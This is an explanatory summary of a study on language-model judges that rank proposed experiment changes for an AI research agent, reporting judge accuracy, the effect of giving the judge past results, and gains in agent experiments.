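Small machine-learning experiments have faster and clearer outcomes. Mule and colleagues, and *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, label pairs of ideas by their benchmark results. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) uses a judge's choices to decide which experiments an AI agent runs. Its ideas are small changes to a program, such as a different learning rate or model architecture, and the result is the change in a measured score. An earlier system, ForeAgent, compared complete programs before running them, whereas *Rehearse* compares changes that the agent has only proposed.

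Ji and Ding first tested the judge on records of past experiments from 39 tasks. Each of the 296 pairs they formed contained two changes to the same version of a program, only one of which improved the score. Three models judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. These consistent verdicts were right 79.5% of the time on average. On 70 further pairs in which both changes had improved the score, the models were less accurate, picking the larger improvement 67.4% of the time.

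Accuracy also depended on how far the agent's work had progressed. The table covers all 366 pairs, and the last column is calculated by giving half credit when the judge's two verdicts conflicted:

| Stage | Past results shown to the judge | Same verdict in both orders | Correct when the verdicts match | Correct with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 76% | 82.8% | 75% |
| After three or more successful changes | None | 85% | 56.9% | 56% |
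| After three or more successful changes | Similar past attempts | 77% | 83.5% | 76% |

Without past results, the judges were less accurate on later pairs, but they more often gave the same answer when the order of the two ideas was swapped. Someone who measured only this consistency would have concluded that the judges were improving. Later pairs may be harder, because the obvious improvements have already been made. But when the judges were shown a few similar past attempts, with notes on whether each had worked, their accuracy on the same late pairs returned to the early level.

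Giving the judge more information sometimes lowered its accuracy. On late pairs with matching verdicts, accuracy was 83.5% when the judge was given a few similar attempts, 80.6% when it was also given the recorded reasons for past failures, and 70.8% when it was given the full history instead. Accuracy fell to 70.2% when the idea descriptions left out why a change should work and how to implement it. A laboratory might therefore improve its rankings more by giving the judge relevant results from past projects than by changing the protocol.

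Ji and Ding then let agents improve a small language model over 100 experiments and repeated each set-up five times. The figures show the average reduction in the model's error measure from its starting value:

| How the agent chose each experiment | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Propose one idea and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose several and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose several and run the judge's choice | 8.4% |
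| Propose several and run the judge's choice, with similar past attempts shown | 10.7% |

Generating more ideas made no difference unless a judge chose among them. This is the most direct evidence here that ranking ideas leads to better results, because the second and third rows differ only in how the agent selects an idea. With only five repeats, the size of the gain is uncertain. The full method also beat the one-idea approach on an image-classification task (2.85% against 2.10%) and a forecasting task (54.0% against 40.1%).

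The experiments don't include a judge that scores each idea alone, so they don't show that pairwise comparison was necessary. They also counted only the training runs towards the budget, not the calls to the judge. Choosing among five ideas took 20 calls, which adds little time when each experiment occupies a machine for half an hour, but could take more time than it saves when an experiment runs for seconds.
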